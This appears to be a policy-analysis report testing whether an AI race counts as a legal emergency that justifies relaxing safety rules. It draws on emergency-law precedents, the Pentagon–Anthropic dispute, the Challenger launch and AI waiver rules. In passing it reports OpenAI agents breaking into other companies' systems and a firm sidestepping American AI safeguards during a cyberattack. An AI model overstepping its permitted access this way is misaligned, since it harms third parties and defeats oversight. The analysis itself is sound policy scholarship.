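In November the task force urged federal agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to a Bloomberg report that appears in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Officials thought fear of enforcement discouraged companies from sharing important information. This reason for relaxing the rules is unrelated to China, and officials could test it within the year by checking whether companies report more incidents. Limiting liability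 would also reduce the penalty for causing incidents.

At the same meeting, officials discussed the pre-release tests under the June order, which were still voluntary. The task force's recommendations are due in early 2027, so at the start of December 2026 American developers had no general federal duty to test a frontier model before release or to report an incident afterwards.

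## What counts as an emergency, and whether an AI race is one

Hegseth told Pentagon officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, but he did not declare an emergency. A legislature can usually relax an AI safety requirement by an ordinary vote, for any reason. A government that claims an emergency wants to act without that vote, or to depart from a rule that binds it. Courts and treaty bodies have developed tests for such claims. They had wars, uprisings and financial crises in mind, but the tests are still the best guide to what separates an emergency from a pressing problem.

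### Emergencies in human rights law

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, lets a government suspend some of its duties under the treaty during a public emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". The government must proclaim the emergency and tell the treaty's other parties which duties it is suspending and why. It may suspend them only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it may never suspend certain rights, including the right not to be tortured.

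Legal experts who met in Siracusa, Sicily, in 1984 set out what should count as an emergency in the Siracusa Principles, which are influential but not binding. The danger must be exceptional and either present or imminent. It must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone do not qualify, nor does fear of a merely potential danger. A government also cannot claim that emergency measures are strictly necessary if its ordinary powers would be enough.

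Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets a similar test. In *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a suspected Irish Republican Army member whom Ireland had held without trial for five months. The court defined an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. Ireland met the definition because a secret army was operating from its territory and attacks were increasing. The ordinary courts could not cope, partly because people were afraid to give evidence.

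The Greek officers who seized power in 1967 failed the same test. They claimed communists were about to take over. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time examined complaints before the court did, put the burden of proof on the government and in 1969 found no imminent threat.

The Belmarsh case concerned a British law, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if it could not deport them. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the government by eight to one. Only Lord Hoffmann rejected the claim that there was an emergency. The others in the majority deferred to the government on that point but found that the law did not fit the threat. It left British suspects free, although some were also dangerous, and it let foreign suspects leave for other countries,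 where they could go on plotting.

The European Court largely agreed in 2009, but it also interpreted Article 15 in ways that help governments. A state may act before disaster strikes, and the court noted that it had never expressly required an emergency to be temporary. It had accepted for many years that there was an emergency in Northern Ireland. The court still considers duration when deciding whether a measure is proportionate, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, insists that the measures themselves be temporary.

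### Necessity between states

A state that breaks an obligation to another state can sometimes plead necessity. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often treat as a statement of existing law, allows the plea only if

- breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril,
- doing so did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states concerned or of the international community,
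- the obligation does not itself rule out the plea, and
- the state did not contribute to the situation.

The commission's commentary limits the last condition to substantial contributions. A country in an AI race would have difficulty meeting the condition about other states, because dropping a rule that guards against a global catastrophe puts people at risk in countries that had no say in the decision.

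In 1997, the International Court of Justice considered what makes a peril imminent, after Hungary abandoned its share of a dam project on the Danube because of possible environmental damage. The court held that a mere possibility of harm is not enough, but a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Hungary lost because the harm was uncertain, and because Hungary had other ways to respond and had helped bring the situation about.

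Arbitrators disagreed about whether Argentina's economic collapse of 2001 excused it for breaking promises to foreign investors. In *CMS* (2005), a tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity because its own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. In *LG&E* (2006), another tribunal excused Argentina's breaches during a period of about 17 months, partly because the investors had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis. Both cases concerned the same crisis, so the result depended in part on who bore the burden of proof.

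### Whether a state may judge its own emergency

World Trade Organization rules let a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Russia used this exception to defend its restrictions on goods travelling from Ukraine across its territory to Central Asia. It argued that no outsider could review its decision.

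In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel held that whether an emergency exists is an objective question that the panel could decide for itself. Once an emergency exists, the state largely decides what is necessary, provided it acts in good faith and its measures could plausibly protect the interest at stake. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly qualified as an emergency. The panel added that political or economic differences alone do not qualify, and that the further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely a state must define its security interests.

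The Belmarsh judges took almost the opposite approach, deferring on whether an emergency existed but examining the response closely. Under either approach, a government has to convince someone else that the emergency exists or that its response is justified.

A second WTO dispute is closer to the claim that an AI race is an emergency. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium, arguing that excess foreign production endangered industries it needed for its security. A panel ruled in 2022 that the situation was not serious enough to be an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the ruling and appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body no longer had any members, so the dispute was left unresolved.

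### Testing a race, a release and an attack

These tests differ in detail but share most of six elements. The danger must be grave, imminent and exceptional. The measures must be temporary, ordinary means must be insufficient, and the party claiming the emergency must not have created it. The table applies these elements to three situations in which someone might want to relax an AI safety requirement.

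| Element | Open-ended technology race | Rival's dangerous release expected next week | AI-enabled attack under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | Possibly, depending on what second place costs | Yes, if tests confirm what the model can do | Yes, if essential services are failing |
| Imminent | No date for the harm | Yes, if the release date is firm | Already happening |
| Exceptional | No, it could last for decades | Yes, unless such releases become routine | Usually |
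| Temporary | No agreed end | Until defenders have prepared | Until defenders contain it |
| Ordinary means insufficient | Rarely, since there is time to legislate | Depends on whether a warning or restricted access would do | Possibly, if a rule is obstructing defenders |
| Not self-made | Doubtful, since each racer adds to the pressure | Usually | Usually, unless the claimant's own system is attacking |

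An open-ended AI race least resembles an emergency in its timing. A race that lasts for years gives no reason to bypass the legislature, which can act within five years even if it cannot act within a week. It is also impossible to say when the emergency would end. A country that reached AGI first might call its lead fragile and keep safety requirements relaxed.

Supporters have two good replies. The Northern Ireland rulings show that an emergency can last a long time, and under the Danube ruling a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain. But people were being killed in Northern Ireland throughout those years, while the harm from losing an AI race is in the future, and forecasters disagree about whether it would happen at all. The replies would be much stronger if intelligence showed that a rival was weeks away from automating AI research and planned to use the result in an attack.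 The danger would then have a date and a mechanism, so the situation would resemble the one in the next column.

Almost every country with an AI industry has contributed to the race, so a strict reading of the requirement not to have created the emergency would stop all of them from ever pleading one. The commission's version is more sensible, since it covers only substantial contributions. It would count most heavily against the leader, whose releases the others are trying to match.

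In the second situation, Halden learns that a rival will publish an open-weight model next Tuesday, and independent testers have confirmed that the model can break into hospital networks. This could well be an emergency, but as in the earlier hospital example, it would justify giving Halden's untested model only to the hospitals' security teams. And if dangerous open models appear every few months, as they may with Chinese developers so close behind, the next one will be foreseeable. Halden should then have a permanent arrangement for helping defenders, so that it no longer needs emergency exceptions.

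An attack under way is the clearest case of an emergency, but it justifies relaxing only the rules that obstruct the defence. One company turned to a Chinese model during a cyberattack because American safeguards had blocked its own defenders. It had a fair case for having those safeguards lifted on its account until the attack was over, but not for letting anyone skip a biological weapons test. Sometimes an attack calls for stricter rules. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026, the urgent task was to contain the agents, so the attack gave OpenAI little reason to monitor them less.

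### American emergency powers

In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency by proclamation but does not define the term. He must name the statutes whose powers he intends to use and inform Congress, and the declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. A declaration lets him use only powers that Congress has written into other laws, so its effect depends on what those laws allow.

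The emergency law most relevant to trade in AI is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets the president block or restrict certain foreign-related transactions in response to an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026). In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and over trade deficits that he called "large and persistent", according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc., et al., v. Trump* (2026), and used the act to impose tariffs. A persistent deficit fits poorly with the requirement that a threat be unusual, and so would an open-ended AI race.

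The challenge to the tariffs reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). On 20 February the justices ruled six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs, because the power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The ruling concerned what the president may do in an emergency and left open whether a trade deficit can be one. Chief Justice Roberts suggested that courts should be sceptical when a president uses an alleged emergency to take powers that belong to Congress, according to SCOTUSblog (2026). But that part of his opinion lacked a majority, because the three Democratic appointees whose votes he needed joined only a different part.

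The act lets a president block exports, so he could use it to keep American models from a foreign rival. It gives him no obvious way to cancel Illinois's audit law or any other domestic safety requirement.

The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to make developers report their safety tests, is best known for letting the president order a company to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. The president does not need to declare an emergency to do this. The act clearly lets the Pentagon have its orders filled first, but it is less clear that the Pentagon can demand a product the company does not sell. Commerce Department rules allow a company to refuse a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its established terms of sale. A developer could argue that its usage limits are among those terms.

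The act also protects companies from liability for what they do to comply with such an order. A president might try to use that protection to override a conflicting state safety rule. Courts would then have to decide whether a law about industrial supply allows this.

Judging by history, courts might not be generous to a government that claims an emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to stop a strike from interrupting weapons production. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three because no statute gave him that power. Steel was vital to the war, but the majority did not think this gave the president authority that Congress had withheld.

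### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most direct attempt to make a developer relax a safety requirement on security grounds began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract permitting "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that using it for surveillance might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

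On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a status that can exclude a company from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. Formal notices followed on 4 March.

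Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. She also considered urgency, because the Constitution normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to reply before the government imposes such a penalty. But the government can act first in a genuine emergency, for example when a suspected terrorist group would move its money if warned.

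Judge Lin found no such emergency. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Future models might contain hidden faults, but the Pentagon decides when to install them, so it had time to hear Anthropic's reply. Hegseth asserted in his letter that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating.

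The other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the label by two to one on 25 September. The statute in that case requires a written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency must also give notice first, unless "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action.

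The majority worried less about sabotage than about control. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had stopped government users more than once. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's reasoning that a "critical defense system" built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Hegseth's two threats are therefore more consistent than they look, because a technology can be both essential and risky if its supplier may restrict how the army uses it.

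The two rulings do not directly contradict each other. The statute in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had wanted to stop saboteurs, not to penalise an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

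The appeals court in Washington gave urgency less attention than it deserved. In April, the judges refused to suspend the label while they considered the case, and called the question of what counts as an urgent national security interest "novel and difficult", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the Pentagon during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic said in its later petition that the majority's September ruling treated procedural shortfalls as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision, The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports.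 On that reasoning, an official who has made up his mind can skip the hearing whether or not the matter is urgent.

The Pentagon's claim is weak on two of the six elements, time and ordinary means. A weapon failing in combat would be grave, and American forces were fighting. But the Pentagon had used Claude under similar limits since March 2025 and planned to keep using it for up to six more months. Hegseth chose the three-day deadline himself. He also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship gradually through ordinary procurement. The government's best argument, that it should not depend on a supplier that can refuse, supports changing suppliers but does not show that anyone had to act before Anthropic could reply.

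On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November. Until the court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

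### The June 2026 export order

The Commerce Department treated urgency as a reason to tighten control of AI in its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order cited urgent security concerns and banned foreign users, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had launched the models days earlier, and it shut them down completely because it could not reliably check users' nationality. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, relays reports that the White House feared China would gain access to Mythos 5 through a weakness Amazon had found.

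Commerce did not need to declare a national emergency, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it permanent power over exports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of that power against frontier models. The act also exempts such decisions from the procedures and court review that apply to most agency actions, so Anthropic had fewer ways to contest the order than it had against the Pentagon.

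The order meets some of the elements of an emergency better than the Pentagon's label does. If a newly released model could help attackers and its safeguards had just failed, the danger was present and the government had a reason to act before a hearing. The controls were also temporary. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

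The order fitted the danger poorly, much as the British detention law did. American criminals could exploit a broken safeguard as easily as foreign criminals could, yet the order named only foreigners. It covered British and Canadian users, although the reported worry was China. If the safeguard was the problem, Commerce could have asked Anthropic to repair it or to withdraw the affected functions for everyone. Commerce may have done so, or may have thought there was no time, but it has not published the evidence needed to tell.

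In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that government officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Whether tightening needs the same evidence

People who worry about AI risk may be tempted to demand much stronger evidence before a government relaxes a safety requirement than before it imposes one. Supporters of faster development may do the reverse. A simple calculation shows when different standards of evidence are justified.

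Let p be the chance that the claimed emergency is real. Let A be the harm the measure does if the emergency is not real, and B the extra harm from failing to act if it is. Acting is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means that p must be greater than

A / (A + B).

If suspending a safe model for 18 days does 1 unit of harm and leaving a dangerous one online does 19, officials should suspend a model when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 5%. If skipping a weapons test without good reason does 19 units of harm, and insisting on it during a real emergency also does 19, they should skip the test only when the chance of a real emergency exceeds 50%. The formula is the same, but the first threshold is lower because a government can undo a mistaken suspension, so it does less harm than mistakenly skipping a test, which could give people a weapon design that nobody can recall.

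Tightening requirements needlessly can also do serious harm. If hospitals were using the suspended model to find flaws in their networks, a needless shutdown might do 10 units of harm, and the threshold would rise to about 34%. A long suspension could also bankrupt a small developer, and lifting the order later would not undo that.

Whatever the threshold, the same facts are relevant whether a government is tightening or relaxing requirements: what the danger is, when it will arrive, how the measure would reduce it and why something milder would not work. If a government does not have to provide these facts when it tightens control, it can use an emergency power to favour one company or punish another. Officials issued the June order while they were fighting Anthropic in court. Outsiders had no published evidence with which to rule out bad faith, though the timing does not show it.

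### The case for deferring to the executive

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule offer the best-known argument against examining emergency claims too closely. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that governments must trade some liberty for security in an emergency, and that judges have no special skill at making the trade. Presidents and ministers have better information, can act quickly and can keep secrets. Courts and legislatures have few of these advantages, so they should defer to the executive until the danger has passed.

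Posner and Vermeule accept that the executive can be wrong, but they argue that judges also make mistakes, such as blocking a measure that would have saved lives, and that critics have not shown that frightened governments generally overreact. They also doubt that emergency powers become permanent as often as people fear, because courts and legislatures tend to reassert themselves afterwards. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they add that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does. A president who wants public trust can limit his own freedom to act, for instance by appointing independent people or members of the other party.

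Judges often sound sympathetic to this view. The Supreme Court majority that struck down Trump's tariffs still claimed "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs" (quoted in Padfield 2026, *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*). The Washington judges were reluctant to manage military purchasing in wartime, which is close to what Posner and Vermeule recommend.

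Critics reply that an official's better information is useful only if he uses it honestly. In 1944 the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that military necessity justified excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Government lawyers had withheld official reports that contradicted parts of the army's account, and in 1983 a federal judge overturned the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had brought the case. With AI, the executive may not have the better information. Michael's memorandum rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works, which Judge Lin thought Anthropic "could have readily dispelled". The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for its developer, so an official who refuses to hear from them knows less than he could.

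In a 2009 article, *In Case of Emergency*, Stephen Holmes, a political theorist at New York University, argued against the assumption that rules get in the way during an emergency. He pointed out that hospital staff follow strict protocols when a patient may be dying, because people in a hurry forget things and make avoidable mistakes. The argument works best for short checks that staff have practised. It would not justify holding a three-month review during a three-day attack, but it does suggest that officials should prepare a quick version of the review in advance.

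David Cole, a law professor at Georgetown, argued in 2003 that courts can be useful even when they rule too late to help the people involved, because their judgments set limits for the next emergency. The Anthropic cases may have this effect. Judge Lin temporarily blocked Hegseth's announcement and later ruled it unlawful, but federal agencies had begun dropping Claude before her first order. The next official who wants to skip a hearing will have to consider her ruling on urgency, and perhaps one from the full appeals court.

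Posner and Vermeule's theory is strongest for an attack under way, when the attackers might do their damage before a judge could finish reading the evidence. It is weakest for a race, because their assurance that courts and legislatures will recover their role depends on the emergency ending, and a technology race may never end. If it never does, deferring to the executive for its duration would permanently transfer power, which they do not defend as an emergency measure.

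## What evidence an exemption should require

Officials asked to relax an AI safety requirement will often have little evidence either way. They may not know what a rival has built or what an untested model can do. When that happens, the outcome usually depends on who has the burden of proof.

Suppose an agency receives 100 requests, 20 of which are justified, and the evidence settles 30 of them, showing that six are justified and 24 are not. If the requester bears the burden of proof, the agency grants six requests and refuses the rest, including 14 it should have granted. If the requirement's defenders bear the burden, the agency grants 76, including 56 it should have refused. Putting the burden on the requester does less harm here if a mistaken refusal is less than four times as bad as a mistaken grant.

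### The Challenger launch decision

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

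The engineers' evidence was suggestive but incomplete. On the coldest earlier flight, soot had blown past a seal, and cold rubber is slower to fill a gap. But soot had also escaped on a flight at 75°F. When asked on the conference call to quantify his concern, the engineer Roger Boisjoly could not, although he had been trying to get relevant data since October. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then approved the launch.

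Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, and that he realised only days later that the roles had switched. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible. Five of the six similar joints held, so a "proof" that all six would fail would have been wrong, but a risk can be far too high even when the equipment will probably work.

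Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager on the call, said that NASA's remarks made little difference to him. He cited tests in which an O-ring still sealed after engineers cut large pieces out of it. The warm flight with soot also gave managers a reason to doubt that temperature was the cause. But under the usual burden of proof, that doubt would have been a reason to wait, because nobody had shown that the seals worked at 26°F.

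NASA had also been waiving its own rules for the joint. In July 1985 the manager of the booster project placed a constraint on launches because of seal damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the fault as an acceptable risk. But six successful flights are weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a 39% chance of disaster, six in a row would succeed about 5% of the time. An AI developer that has skipped a test on six models without an accident has equally weak evidence that the seventh is safe.

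Competition added to the pressure to launch. According to the Online Ethics Center's *The Space Shuttle Challenger Disaster*, unforeseen competition from the European Space Agency meant NASA had to prove the shuttle's value by flying reliably on a very ambitious schedule.

Hegseth deliberately shifted part of the burden in the same direction in a September 2026 memorandum on defences against drones. Officials must give a signed explanation when they reject a request, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Unlike the Challenger decision, however, the memorandum still ties approval to evidence. Officials can give interim approval when testing indicates a low or manageable risk, and they may skip a repeat safety review only if no change to the system or its use has created new risk.

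### Exemptions that already require evidence

Legislators and officials have written evidence tests into exemptions from many kinds of rules. The table quotes the operative words of seven of these tests. The last three concern AI.

| What the exemption allows | Operative words | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency use of an unapproved medical product (US) | "may be effective"; "no adequate, approved, and available alternative" | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Until the emergency declaration ends |
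| A federal rule without public comment (US) | "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" | The agency making the rule | None |
| Toxic air pollution above a legal limit (US) | Technology "is not available"; "national security interests" | President | Two years, renewable |
| An order to keep a power plant running (US) | "an emergency exists" | Energy secretary | 90 days, renewable, if the order conflicts with environmental law |
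| Sale or use of a high-risk AI system before its assessment is complete (EU) | "exceptional reasons" such as public security or protecting life | National market surveillance authority | While the assessment continues |
| Federal use of high-impact AI without a required safety practice (US) | "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" | The agency's Chief AI Officer | Yearly recertification |
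| An autonomous weapon without senior review (US) | "urgent military need" | Deputy Secretary of Defense | None |

The medical exemption has the most demanding test. Normally a drug's maker must provide substantial evidence that the drug works. In an emergency, the FDA needs only a reasonable belief that a product may be effective, but it must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks and that no adequate alternative exists. These two findings closely resemble premises 4 and 5 of the race argument.

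In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19, based on laboratory studies and limited reports from patients. It withdrew the authorisation in June, after a large trial had found no benefit. The agency demanded much more evidence for vaccines, because healthy people would take them, and expected trials to follow participants for a median of at least two months after the last dose. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 participants and found its vaccine 95% effective. The FDA could therefore set a higher standard under the same statute when more people would bear the risk, and this approach would also suit AI.

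American agencies normally invite public comment on a proposed rule, but they can skip this step for "good cause" if they publish their reasons with the rule. Congress's audit office found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal, and cited good cause for 77% of those.

A 2012 good-cause case is close to the race claim. Navistar, an American engine maker, was running out of the credits that let it sell truck engines above a pollution limit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rushed out a rule that let Navistar keep selling the engines if it paid a penalty. Mack and Volvo, whose engines met the limit, sued. The D.C. Circuit found no good cause, because the rule's only purpose was "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices". A developer that asks to skip a test because it started late is in a similar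 position to Navistar.

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act also sets a factual test for exemptions, but President Trump published little evidence when he applied it in 2025. No earlier president is known to have used this exemption. The EPA invited companies to apply by email, and in April Trump exempted dozens of coal plants for two years from tighter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants. He determined that the necessary technology was not commercially viable. A year earlier, the EPA had found that most coal plants already met the new limit on particulate pollution. Some of the exempted plants may have had difficulty complying, but the proclamation gave no evidence about any individual plant. In July he exempted chemical makers, sterilisation plants and others, and environmental groups challenged the exemptions in court.

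Energy secretaries used to issue most orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act during short crises. In December 2022, for example, the department let grid operators run plants beyond their pollution limits for a few days because of a winter storm. In May 2025, eight days before the Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay open, citing a risk of summer shortages. He renewed the order in August and November. Michigan's chief utility regulator denied that there was an emergency, and by the end of September the plant's owner had reported net costs of $80 million. A forecast of shortages can be good evidence, but each renewal needed new evidence, because the summer demand cited in May could not justify a renewal in November.

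These cases suggest that a strictly worded standard is not enough. Trump's standard, "is not available", sounds stricter than the FDA's "may be effective", but he published little to support his determination, while the FDA examined trial data.

### The evidence tests in AI rules

Under Article 46 of the EU's AI Act, a national authority can let a provider market a specific high-risk system before its formal assessment is complete. The request must be "duly justified", and the authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The European Commission and other member states have 15 days to object.

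In some urgent cases, such as a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to life, police and civil protection authorities may use a system and request authorisation afterwards. If the national authority refuses, they must stop using it immediately and discard the results. Falling behind a competitor is not one of the listed grounds, though a company might try to argue that it is covered by the ground protecting "key industrial and infrastructural assets". Nobody can yet judge how strictly authorities will apply the article, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027.

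The waiver in OMB's memorandum M-25-21 has been in use for longer. FedScoop contacted 28 federal agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, an article on the compliance deadline that passed in April 2026. The article identified one waiver in use but gave no government-wide total. The Energy Department had waived an independent review for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it classed the tool as not high-impact, so the review should not have been mandatory.

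Agencies can avoid the requirements without a waiver by reclassifying a system as not high-impact, so one known waiver does not show that they almost always comply. FedScoop also found that the Energy Department had reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools this way and that the EPA had reclassified a records system. Both decisions may have been right, since an office assistant is rarely used to make decisions about anyone's rights. But requiring evidence for waivers has little effect if officials can reclassify a system on weaker evidence.

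Agencies also set their own conditions. The National Archives lets its Chief AI Officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, according to the National Law Review. By contrast, the Department of Homeland Security's revised directive lets its Chief AI Officer waive any of the department's own AI requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document technical and operational reasons and cannot override law or government-wide policy, so the M-25-21 test still applies to high-impact systems.

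The test for autonomous weapons is weaker. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define that term, and it sets no standard of proof or expiry date for the waiver. But the waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the duties to test the weapon and check its legality remain.

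Outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has ever waived its senior review of autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. Breaking Defense points out that this could mean either that no weapon had met the criteria or that those that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department later refused to discuss reviews of particular weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. A legislative provision in the AGORA archive would require the department to tell congressional committees about each waiver within 30 days, including its rationale and expected duration.

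In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* was still discussing the coming update in late July, and the 2023 text remains the latest known version. NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. Waivers of that rule last at most a year, and agencies must report them to presidential advisers (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The updated directive could easily set the same limits on weapons waivers.

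### A test for each premise

The better precedents require specific findings. The table does the same for the five premises of the race argument.

| Premise | Supporting evidence | Who holds it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival is close | Independent tests of its models; a confirmed release date | The rival, government evaluators, intelligence agencies | Much weaker results on tests the rival could not train for |
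| Coming second would do grave harm | A specific loss, with a date and a mechanism | Governments for military losses, developers for commercial ones | Earlier lags of the same length that did no lasting damage |
| The requirement costs enough time to change who leads | Schedules, and records of what work stopped during earlier tests | The developer | Research that continued during tests; delays the developer caused itself |
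| The harm avoided exceeds the added risk | Preliminary tests, results from earlier models, estimates of both harms | The developer and outside evaluators | Signs of dangerous capabilities; a rival likely to relax its own rules in response |
| No safer measure would protect the lead | A list of alternatives with their costs and the reasons they fail | The developer, testers and the regulator | One alternative that works in time |

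The party requesting an exemption does not always hold the relevant evidence. American courts separate the burden of production, the duty to put evidence forward, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In an AI case, the developer should produce its own schedules, and the government should check what it can about the rival. If neither can establish how close the rival is, the developer should not get the exemption.

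On the fourth premise, a developer that has not looked for dangerous capabilities should not be able to cite finding none as evidence. It should at least run the most important tests on an earlier version, and outside evaluators should confirm that the new version is not much more capable.

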